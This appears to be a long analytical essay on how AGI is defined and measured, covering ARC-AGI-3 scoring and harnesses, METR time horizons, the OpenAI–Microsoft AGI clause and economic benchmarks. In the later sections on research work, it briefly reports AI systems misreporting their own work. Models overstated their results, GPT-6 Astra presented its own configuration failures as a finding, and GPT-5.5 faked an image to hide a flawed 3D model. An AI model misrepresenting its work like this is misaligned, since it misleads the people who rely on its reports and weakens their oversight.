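Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds for a missing ability "capability contortions". One of their examples is giving a model a very long record of its earlier work because it can't remember the work itself. They object that this is inefficient and expensive, and that it fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. Those are good reasons to expect bad results, but an examiner could measure the results directly. If an agent learned a job over several months by using notes, its employer would have little reason to care that it scored zero on memory.

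It's also hard to say what counts as a workaround. GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that let it write out intermediate steps before answering, and the examiners counted its correct answers as reasoning. One could equally say that it used its strength in writing to make up for weak reasoning.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this causes problems. A system that looks up a historical event online shows that it can search, but not that it remembers the event. A model would also count as more intelligent whenever someone improved its harness, just as a person would count as more intelligent when using a calculator.

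The main reply to the criticism that such definitions are human-centred is that humans are the only agreed example of general intelligence, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues start from them. This is a good reason to compare AI with people, but a weaker reason to use these ten abilities. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is based on how people differ from one another. Factor analysis can't identify a separate ability if nearly everyone has it to the same degree, even though a machine might lack it. For example, IQ tests don't check whether people can tell their own words from someone else's, because almost everyone can.

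Both DeepMind teams partly accept the objection. Morris and colleagues warn that tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for AI, and note that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distances with lasers.

A list of human abilities is probably more useful for finding a system's weaknesses than for deciding whether it is an AGI. A score of zero for memory storage is a good reason to check whether the system can learn a job. If it can, by whatever means, the job didn't require that ability in its human form. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still need to show how weakness in each faculty affects real work.

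## Testing AI on unfamiliar games without instructions

The card game with the unstated sorting rule is a tiny part of the battery from Hendrycks and colleagues, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has built a whole benchmark from similar tasks. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games without instructions. The player has to find out by trying what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. This is probably the closest thing to a direct test of the ability to figure things out, because the examiner controls both how new the problems are and how much help the player gets.

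### The games and the people who tried them

Each game is turn-based and takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. On each turn, the player can press one of a few keys, undo the last action or click on a cell. According to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the designers could assume only that players have very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They had to avoid letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows how the game responds, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

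The designers also had a practical check for novelty, similar to the use of program lengths in Chollet's formula. If one program could solve two games and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar.

The AI is told only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and which actions are available. Anyone can play 25 of the games online. ARC Prize keeps another 55 private for testing commercial models and 55 more for its own contest. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones.

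To test how well people play the games, ARC Prize recruited nearly 500 members of the public to play at a testing center in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, with a 30-minute limit, and half of the attempts ended in less than seven and a half minutes. About ten people tried each game. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level, which is what it means when it says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games.

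### How the score works

ARC Prize scores each level that an AI completes by comparing its number of actions with a human's:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions, an AI that also takes 10 earns 100 percent, one that takes 12 earns about 69 percent, and one that takes 20 earns 25 percent. ARC Prize stops the AI at five times the human figure, or 50 actions in this example, so the slowest possible success earns 4 percent. Squaring the ratio of human to AI actions is meant to penalize systems that try everything until something works. Only actions that affect the game count, so an AI can think for any length of time between them.

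Later levels count more. In a game with six levels, the weights are 1 to 6, which add up to 21. A system that completes the first three levels at human speed and then gets stuck has done half the levels but earns (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 21, or about 29 percent. The total score is the average of the scores for all games.

The scoring rules have changed slightly since launch, when the human figure came from the second-best of about ten first-time players and no level could earn more than 100 percent. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. One lucky player could set an unreasonable standard, and someone who easily beat the standard on every level but one would still score below 100 percent. The human figure is now the median among people who completed the level. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a level can also earn up to 115 percent,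 which can offset a slow level in the same game, though the game's total score still can't exceed 100 percent. The two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester's score at 48 percent, an estimate from the records of the test sessions. The average can be well below 100 percent even when every game counts as solvable, because only two people out of ten need to solve a game, and the average includes the eight who may have got stuck. ARC Prize's own figures for the public games list 342 attempts, and the successes add up to 145, or about 42 percent. All ten people who tried one of the games finished it, but only two out of 14 finished another. People who finish also lose points for extra actions.

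A score of 100 percent is therefore far above what a typical person gets. It roughly means playing every level of every game as efficiently as the typical person who completed that level, and only a small, unrepresentative group completed the hardest levels. The 48 percent seems to come from the public games, so the average on the private ones is probably lower.

momom2, a LessWrong user, compared the launch claim that humans solve 100 percent of the games and AI less than 1 percent to p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. This is a fair complaint about the 100 percent, which describes the games rather than any person's score. It is much weaker as a complaint about the other half. Since any completed level earns at least 4 percent, a model with a total of 0.5 percent can have completed at most about an eighth of the levels, counted by weight. The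 best model in March 2026 scored 0.5 percent, so a gentler formula would have left a large gap between AI and the average person.

### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

The gap closed within six months. The scores below are all from the 55 private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The right-hand column shows scores with a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning from one action to the next.

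| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.4% | |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| By December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
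| By December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

Faisal (2026) gives the figures for December in *ARC Prize 2026*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the Opus 5 result and also that the model translated the games into algebraic notation, which researchers hadn't seen a model do before.

GPT-6 Astra went further in the same direction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the compact shorthand the model invented for each game. In a game with colored mechanisms that grow and shrink, its notes recorded each mechanism's current length, the coordinates of the button that controls it, and a plan such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in which 8 and 10 stand for colors. In another game, it tracked the turn number, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. When ARC Prize let it run code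 in a more elaborate harness, the model wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added one for combat and one to predict the patrols' movements. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened.

This looks a lot like figuring something out, because the model forms a theory of how the game works, tests it, and uses it to plan. But the human testers had no scratch pad or programming tools, so the results with code aren't comparable with theirs.

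With the harness that preserves reasoning, and at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, and about 52 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model figures out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Before launch, the ARC Prize team had expected that even an AI that could solve the games would need a lot more exploration than a person.

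The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers around $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they solved. The benchmark counts actions because they show how much experience a player needed, which is close to what Chollet means by learning efficiently, but an employer would also consider the cost.

### The model or the model with its harness

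The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. After each action, it discards the model's private reasoning and keeps only its written reply, so the model has to include in that reply any reasoning it will need later. In July, OpenAI's researchers were trying to understand why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly and found that the harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once the total exceeded 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 grids fit in that space. Some levels take people around 50 actions, so a model could lose the record of a level's start before reaching the end.

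OpenAI's researchers then turned on two settings that the company uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old history instead of deleting it. With these settings, the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 38.3 percent on the public games, up from 13.3 percent, and produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the harness that preserves reasoning, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard one. There is presumably little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the improvement may come from better handling of the history. Constantin also objects to a comparison widely shared at launch, 99.9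 percent for Astra against 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two models had used different harnesses.

Whether the higher score is legitimate depends on what one wants to know. ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats all companies alike and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so in this respect the second harness is closer to the conditions under which people played. It is also closer to how customers use the model, which is what matters under a functional definition like Grady and Huang's.

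Even ARC Prize's claim to treat everyone alike is open to dispute. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports an argument over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. Chollet's rule in the same article seems about right. He excludes any harness that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge about it, but allows general settings that are available to every customer, as long as ARC Prize reports them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

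Harnesses of the first kind can be very effective. The technical report mentions one that gets 100 percent on the public games by replaying human solutions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several agents that scored 99 to 100 percent on those games in July, one of them for only $400. One of these agents writes a program that imitates the game, checks the program, and then uses it to plan. Some of the intelligence in such a system belongs to the people who decided it should work that way.

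Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tested the harnesses on all 25. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a variant of the game TR87, compared with zero without it. On another game, BP35, it scored zero with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that success with such a harness doesn't carry over from games its designers have seen to games they haven't.

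That conclusion goes further than the example, which shows that the harness was unreliable on new games but not that it worked only on old ones. TR87 isn't one of the three games that the report names as targets, so the designers apparently hadn't seen it or BP35. If so, the harness worked on one unfamiliar game, TR87, and failed on the other. BP35 is also much harder for people, since two out of 14 testers finished it, compared with six out of 12 for TR87.

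The 2026 contest provides a better test, because ARC Prize runs the entries on games that nobody outside the organization has been able to study. Tufa Labs, a research team, won with 72.56 percent, well above GPT-6 Astra's score with the standard harness. ARC Prize describes the team's leading entry in June as using a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. So a harness that people designed for this type of game can work on games they have never seen, and a high score doesn't require a very capable model. But the designers need to know roughly what type of game to expect, which a person who walks into the testing center doesn't know.

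### What failing shows

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Ordinary people can learn these games in a few minutes, so a system that can't learn them isn't an AGI by that definition. When ARC Prize published its data on human players in the spring, it presented the data as proof that AGI does not yet exist.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that the models failed because they couldn't learn. GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, so the harness caused much of its earlier failure. Poor vision might explain some of the rest. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports an experiment with text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, which replaced the grids with short strings, and people no longer needed fewer actions than the models. But the experiment covered only five games, and the text versions were approximate because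 some of the puzzles are inherently spatial. ARC Prize argues that perception isn't the obstacle, since Opus 4.6 could play TR87 almost perfectly from the same grids once it had the right harness. But that harness let the model analyze the grids with code, which may be the help that a model with poor spatial vision needs.

Failing at one game also shows very little, because most human attempts failed too. Twelve people couldn't finish the game BP35, but that doesn't mean they lack general intelligence. Failure counts strongly against a system only when it fails at nearly all of the games, as every leading model did in March.

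### What passing shows

After Astra's result, ARC Prize wrote that it was not claiming the model was an AGI, and that it had made clear at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove a model was one. Its reason is that the games cover a small part of what people can learn. Each game has fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. When someone runs a shop, customers are unpredictable and it often takes months to find out whether a decision was good.

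This asymmetry is sound up to a point, and Morris and colleagues made the same point about Marcus's five tasks. However, if failing is evidence against AGI, passing must be at least some evidence for it. The more likely a system that isn't an AGI is to pass, the weaker that evidence is.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is an AGI, and that an AGI would pass a test on unfamiliar games 95 percent of the time. If other systems would pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass should raise the estimate from 20 to about 70 percent. If they would pass 60 percent of the time, it should rise only to about 28 percent. Failing would lower it to about 1 percent in the first case and 3 percent in the second. These numbers are invented, but they show why failing can be nearly decisive even when passing is not.

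The main reason to choose a number closer to 60 is that developers can train their models on similar games. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the benchmark, which used static puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 once named the colors of a puzzle correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention the benchmark. This suggests that its training data included many such puzzles. A developer can also use a model to generate millions of new puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Keeping the test puzzles private doesn't help much if the training puzzles cover nearly everything that could come up.

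There is some evidence of this for ARC-AGI-3 as well. Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after the format became public. The Decoder compares its large improvement on ARC-AGI-3 with its much smaller improvement over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. On a game that combined the rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used. Astra also came out after the format was public, so the same doubt applies to it.

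Even so, training on the genre can't fully explain Astra's performance. The private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, and Astra still had to discover the rules of each one. It did so in fewer actions than most people who succeeded. Someone who has played hundreds of puzzle games also learns a new one faster, and we don't usually conclude that they already knew the answer. Astra seems able to figure out short, self-contained problems whose rules never change. This was one of the main abilities people doubted language models had, and in March there was good evidence for that doubt.

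ARC Prize has followed each version of its test with a harder one, but it planned this from early on, so it is probably not moving the goalposts. OpenAI's o3 model reached 87.5 percent on the first version in December 2024, which *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* called a genuine breakthrough. The second version appeared in March 2025. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24 percent, and the best in 2026 scored 91 percent. The third version lasted about six months. The technical report calls the distance between AI and human-level AGI a moving target that requires new versions.

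The plan needs a stopping point. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". By that standard, the series should end when nobody can come up with another such test, and repeated failure to find one would be better evidence of AGI than a perfect score on any single version. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will focus on what its designers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. If ordinary people can do those tasks in an afternoon, the standard will be the same as before. If the tasks require invention that most people never manage, ARC Prize will have set a much higher standard than what members of the public can do in its testing center, and a model that fails might still learn as well as most humans.

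## Definitions by the work a system can do

A high score on unfamiliar games like those in ARC-AGI-3 is only indirect evidence that an AI could do a job. Some definitions of AGI are based directly on the ability to do jobs. The best known, in OpenAI's charter, describes AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) shows that OpenAI has kept that wording since at least March 2019.

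"Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that only makes a worker faster, and "outperform" is stricter than anything in Grady and Huang's definition. "Most" is harder to apply, because it depends on how one measures the value of work. Suppose people earn $60 billion a year for office work and $40 billion for manual work, and an AI learns to do all the office work better than they do. It outperforms humans at 60 percent of the work by value, so it is an AGI. Competition then cuts the price of office work by 90 percent, and nobody buys more of it. Office work is now worth $6 billion out of $46 billion, or 13 percent, so the AI no longer qualifies, although its abilities haven't changed. One can avoid this by fixing prices as of a certain date, much as Miessler compares AI with a knowledge worker from 2022.

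Pay is also a poor guide to how difficult a job is for AI. METR (2026) notes that when OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't correlate with how often the models succeeded. A system could therefore do most of the jobs in a field but earn less than half of the total pay, or earn most of the pay by doing a minority of the jobs.

### Hiring an agent, and Ng's Turing-AGI Test

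In their essay for Sequoia Capital, Grady and Huang suggest a more casual test, which they credit to Sarah Guo: whether one can hire the agent. They expect this to be possible soon, and add that people can already "hire" GPT-5.2, Claude, Grok or Gemini. The quotation marks, which are theirs, matter because paying for a subscription is different from hiring a person. An employer expects to explain the job to a new employee, correct some early mistakes and then mostly let them work on their own.

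The AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a test that is much closer to this. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, calls it the Turing-AGI Test, and it works as follows:

1. The test subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom.
2. A judge designs several days of work, which the subject doesn't know about in advance.
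3. The subject goes through any training, does the work and gets feedback along the way. For example, it might train as a call center operator and then take calls.
4. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

Alan Turing's original test required a computer to pass for a human in a text conversation. Ng points out that in the Loebner Prize, a contest that ran this test, imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges. He thinks Turing was right to let the judge ask for anything, and he keeps that part of the idea. Developers can't easily tune a model to a job the judge hasn't invented yet.

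Ng doesn't specify how many jobs an AI has to pass. One success at a call center would satisfy the wording of the test, but he also defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and one job is weak evidence of that. An AI that can do only 90 percent of jobs has about a 4 percent chance of passing 30 randomly chosen ones, so passing all 30 would be quite convincing, but testing that many would take months of work by judges and professionals.

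The skilled human needs defining too. Ng's example seems to allow a comparison with either an operator who has ten years of experience or one who has just finished the same training as the AI. The experienced operator would be much harder to match.

### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For several years, a definition of AGI had legal force because, under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The wording in OpenAI's charter is too vague for that purpose, because either company could have disputed what "most" or "outperform" meant.

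According to a December 2024 report by The Information, which Willison quotes, the companies had instead agreed to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

That makes sense as a commercial term, since it let Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI could pay its investors in full, but it gives strange results as a definition of general intelligence. The same model might earn $100 billion with no competitors and very little if five other companies sold something equally good at cost. A narrow product could also qualify if enough people paid for it.

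In October 2025, the companies changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). The verdict mattered less by then, because Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI. Its exclusive rights still lasted only until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

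In February 2026, the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies, which seems right, since fixed dates have replaced the event that used to trigger the changes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that he thought AGI was here, but this apparently had no effect on what either company owed the other.

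### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of the tasks that an AI can complete, which is narrower than the value of its work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. To find how long each task takes a person, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do it, and averages the times of those who succeed. The set has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each AI agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

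The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do by how long they take people. People often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work by itself, but agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

A model with a horizon of about two hours can be much more likely to succeed at some two-hour tasks than at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

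By spring 2026, the best agents were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, puts the leading result at 16 hours, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives about 4 hours for the same model at an 80 percent success rate. For a slightly older model, Claude Opus 4.6, Understanding AI reports a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had few others hard enough to show its limits.

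METR published a new version of its time horizon measure in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Naam cites Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models on the market, which Todd extrapolated from a general index of capability.

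Marcus objects that the graph covers only software and doesn't show whether a model could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. METR largely agrees. In a January 2026 note, it reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer. It also reports a horizon of about two minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet at making coffee in the real world. An 8-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs, METR says, because METR's tasks are tidier than most work and have clear criteria for success.

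### How the required reliability decides the verdict

Marcus's other objection is that succeeding half the time is a low bar. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate, so that every extra hour of work adds the same risk, and it completes half of all 8-hour tasks. Its chance of completing a task that takes *t* hours is then

*p* = 2<sup>−*t*/8</sup>

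and the longest task it can do with a success rate of *p* is 8 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2.6 hours |
| 90% | 1.2 hours |
| 95% | 36 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 42 seconds |

If an AGI must be able to do a day's work, this agent qualifies when the required success rate is 50 percent but falls far short when it is 99 percent.

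The success rate an employer needs depends on how easy it is to check the result. If a failed attempt costs little and anyone can recognize a good one, the employer can run the agent seven times, and the chance that every attempt fails is less than 1 percent, provided the attempts fail independently. Repeated attempts wouldn't have helped with the one-third of tasks on which GPT-5 always failed.

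Agents' time horizons shrink more than a constant failure rate predicts when the required success rate rises from 50 to 80 percent. Under a constant failure rate, the 50 percent horizon is about three times the 80 percent horizon. It was about four times as long for Mythos Preview and, by Huxiu's figures, about ten times as long for GPT-6. This is probably partly because agents are bad at some kinds of task, however short. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* summarizes OpenAI's data on its own researchers' work, in which agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing software for running models.

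METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### Sequoia's forecast of a century's work by 2037

Grady and Huang extrapolate METR's trend, assuming that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. They conclude that agents should reliably complete tasks that take a human expert a day by 2028, tasks that take a year by 2034, and tasks that take a century by 2037. One can check their arithmetic by starting from the 30 minutes of reliable work they credited agents with in January 2026, and assuming an 8-hour day and a 2,000-hour working year. The last column uses a doubling time of four months, which Newsroom America gives for METR's original trend.

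| Length of task | Doublings from 30 minutes | Date at 7 months per doubling | Date at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 4 | May 2028 | May 2027 |
| A year | 12 | Around the start of 2033 | Around the start of 2030 |
| A century | 18.6 | Late 2036 | Early 2032 |

The forecast's arithmetic is correct, and errors in the starting point would not change the forecast much. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift each date by only about eight months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

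Doublings at different task lengths may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easier range may make later progress look easier than it is, and there is no data on tasks that take a year.

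With a doubling time of seven months, 30 minutes would have grown to about an hour and a half by December 2026. If an 80 percent success rate counts as reliable, agents were already well ahead of that on METR's tasks in the spring, but behind it on real work inside AI companies. Naam calculates from the companies' own data that agents reached 80 percent only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even with OpenAI's figure adjusted upwards for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools.

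Some of this gap comes from how people measure human time. METR's professionals are new to each task, while a researcher at OpenAI knows the code and may finish the same task in a tenth of the time. But the estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times as long as Naam's figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google, so a tenfold difference in human speed explains only part of the gap. The rest presumably comes from real work being messier than test tasks. Agents are getting better at messy work too. OpenAI estimates that the share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks they completed without human intervention rose from 13 to 35 percent between March and October 2026.

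One of Grady and Huang's main examples of a century's work, cross-referencing 200,000 clinical trials, also doesn't fit the measure they extrapolate. A century of work is about 200,000 hours, or one hour per trial, and many agents could divide the trials among themselves. METR says that a thousand separate one-hour problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent might therefore get through most of the trials long before 2037. Their other main example, rewriting the entire US tax code to make it coherent, fits much better because a change in one place affects many others.

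### Solved mathematical problems and rejected research

The most impressive open-ended work by AI in 2026 was in mathematics. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Its computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In December, djbinder's LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* reported that mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025.

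This is strong evidence that AI can figure out things that the best human experts couldn't, but the evidence comes from more than one system. The AGI Society points out that OpenAI used an unreleased model to find the Navier–Stokes proof and GPT-6 Astra to formalize and verify it, so the discovery doesn't show what Astra can do by itself.

AI did much worse at research on AI in the same year. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, let models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can figure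 out such a method themselves. In July, Kirgis and colleagues had reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents could do all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both of the agents' studies.

These are small samples, with one training method and two research questions, but evidence from other kinds of research work is similar. METR's update included a task in which models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI some of Epoch's regular work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards they apply to staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. In a pilot experiment,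 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of these newer models met the standard for employees.

AI can solve a Millennium Prize problem and then misread its own pilot experiment, probably because the two tasks differ in how easily the results can be checked. A computer can check a formal proof with complete reliability, so failed attempts hardly matter. If each of 10,000 independent attempts had a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, at least one would almost certainly succeed, and the checker would identify it. No similar checker exists for research plans. Checkable answers also make training easier, because developers can automatically reward a model for being right.

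If this is correct, the results in mathematics are a poor guide to how soon agents will be good at choosing research questions or running a shop. But they do show that AI can do more than apply methods it has already seen.

### Whether economic measures track ability

One objection to economic measures is that they depend on adoption, price and human help as much as on what the AI can do. This clearly applies to the $100 billion profit measure, but much less to the charter's definition or Ng's test, because a system could satisfy either before anyone had bought it.

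The Remote Labor Index comes fairly close to testing the charter's definition. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well. The score doesn't depend on how widely the AI is used or how much it costs to run. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1 percent, while the best agent eight months earlier scored 2.5 percent. That was rapid progress, but still far short of the "most" in the charter's definition.

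AI evaluators would have been cheaper, but they scored the work far too high, and gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that humans did. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed. To catch this, an evaluator had to open the 3D model in the right software and look at the geometry.

Adoption is a better sign of ability than the objection implies, but it lags ability. Hong and colleagues explain that a person must still find and fix every mistake in work that meets 65 percent of the criteria, so employers have little reason to hand the task over. Once AI meets all the criteria, they can hand it over immediately. This happened at Epoch, which now partly automates making basic charts. Usage could therefore stay low for years while ability rises steadily, then jump after a small improvement.

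Price is hard to separate from ability when measuring the work a system can do. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human produce the same improvement. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a contest to train a language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours for each 1 percent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. If computing became cheaper, these horizons would rise even if the models stayed the same.

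Still, a definition that ignored cost could count a system as AGI even if it spent a million dollars on each customer call. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents per day in October 2026, twice the cost of an eight-hour workday at METR's assumed wage. Separate figures for what a system can do and what it costs would be more informative.

Human help is the hardest of the three to remove. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. This comparison can help in choosing a model for a researcher, but a model could also become more helpful by explaining its work better, without getting any further alone. OpenAI's figures for tasks that agents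 complete without human intervention are closer to what the charter means by "highly autonomous". But TechRadar reports that even in these tasks, work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct.

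## Whether performance is enough to show intelligence

Grady and Huang think that whether an agent gets a result matters more than how it does so. Someone could accept everything AI did in 2026, from the Navier–Stokes proof to the unfamiliar games, and still disagree, because a system might get intelligent-looking results in an unintelligent way. *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Feser, 2026) separates two questions: what it would be for AI to have intelligence, and how anyone could tell that it does. People who judge AI by its results may be answering either one.

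### Behaviorism, functionalism and behavior as evidence

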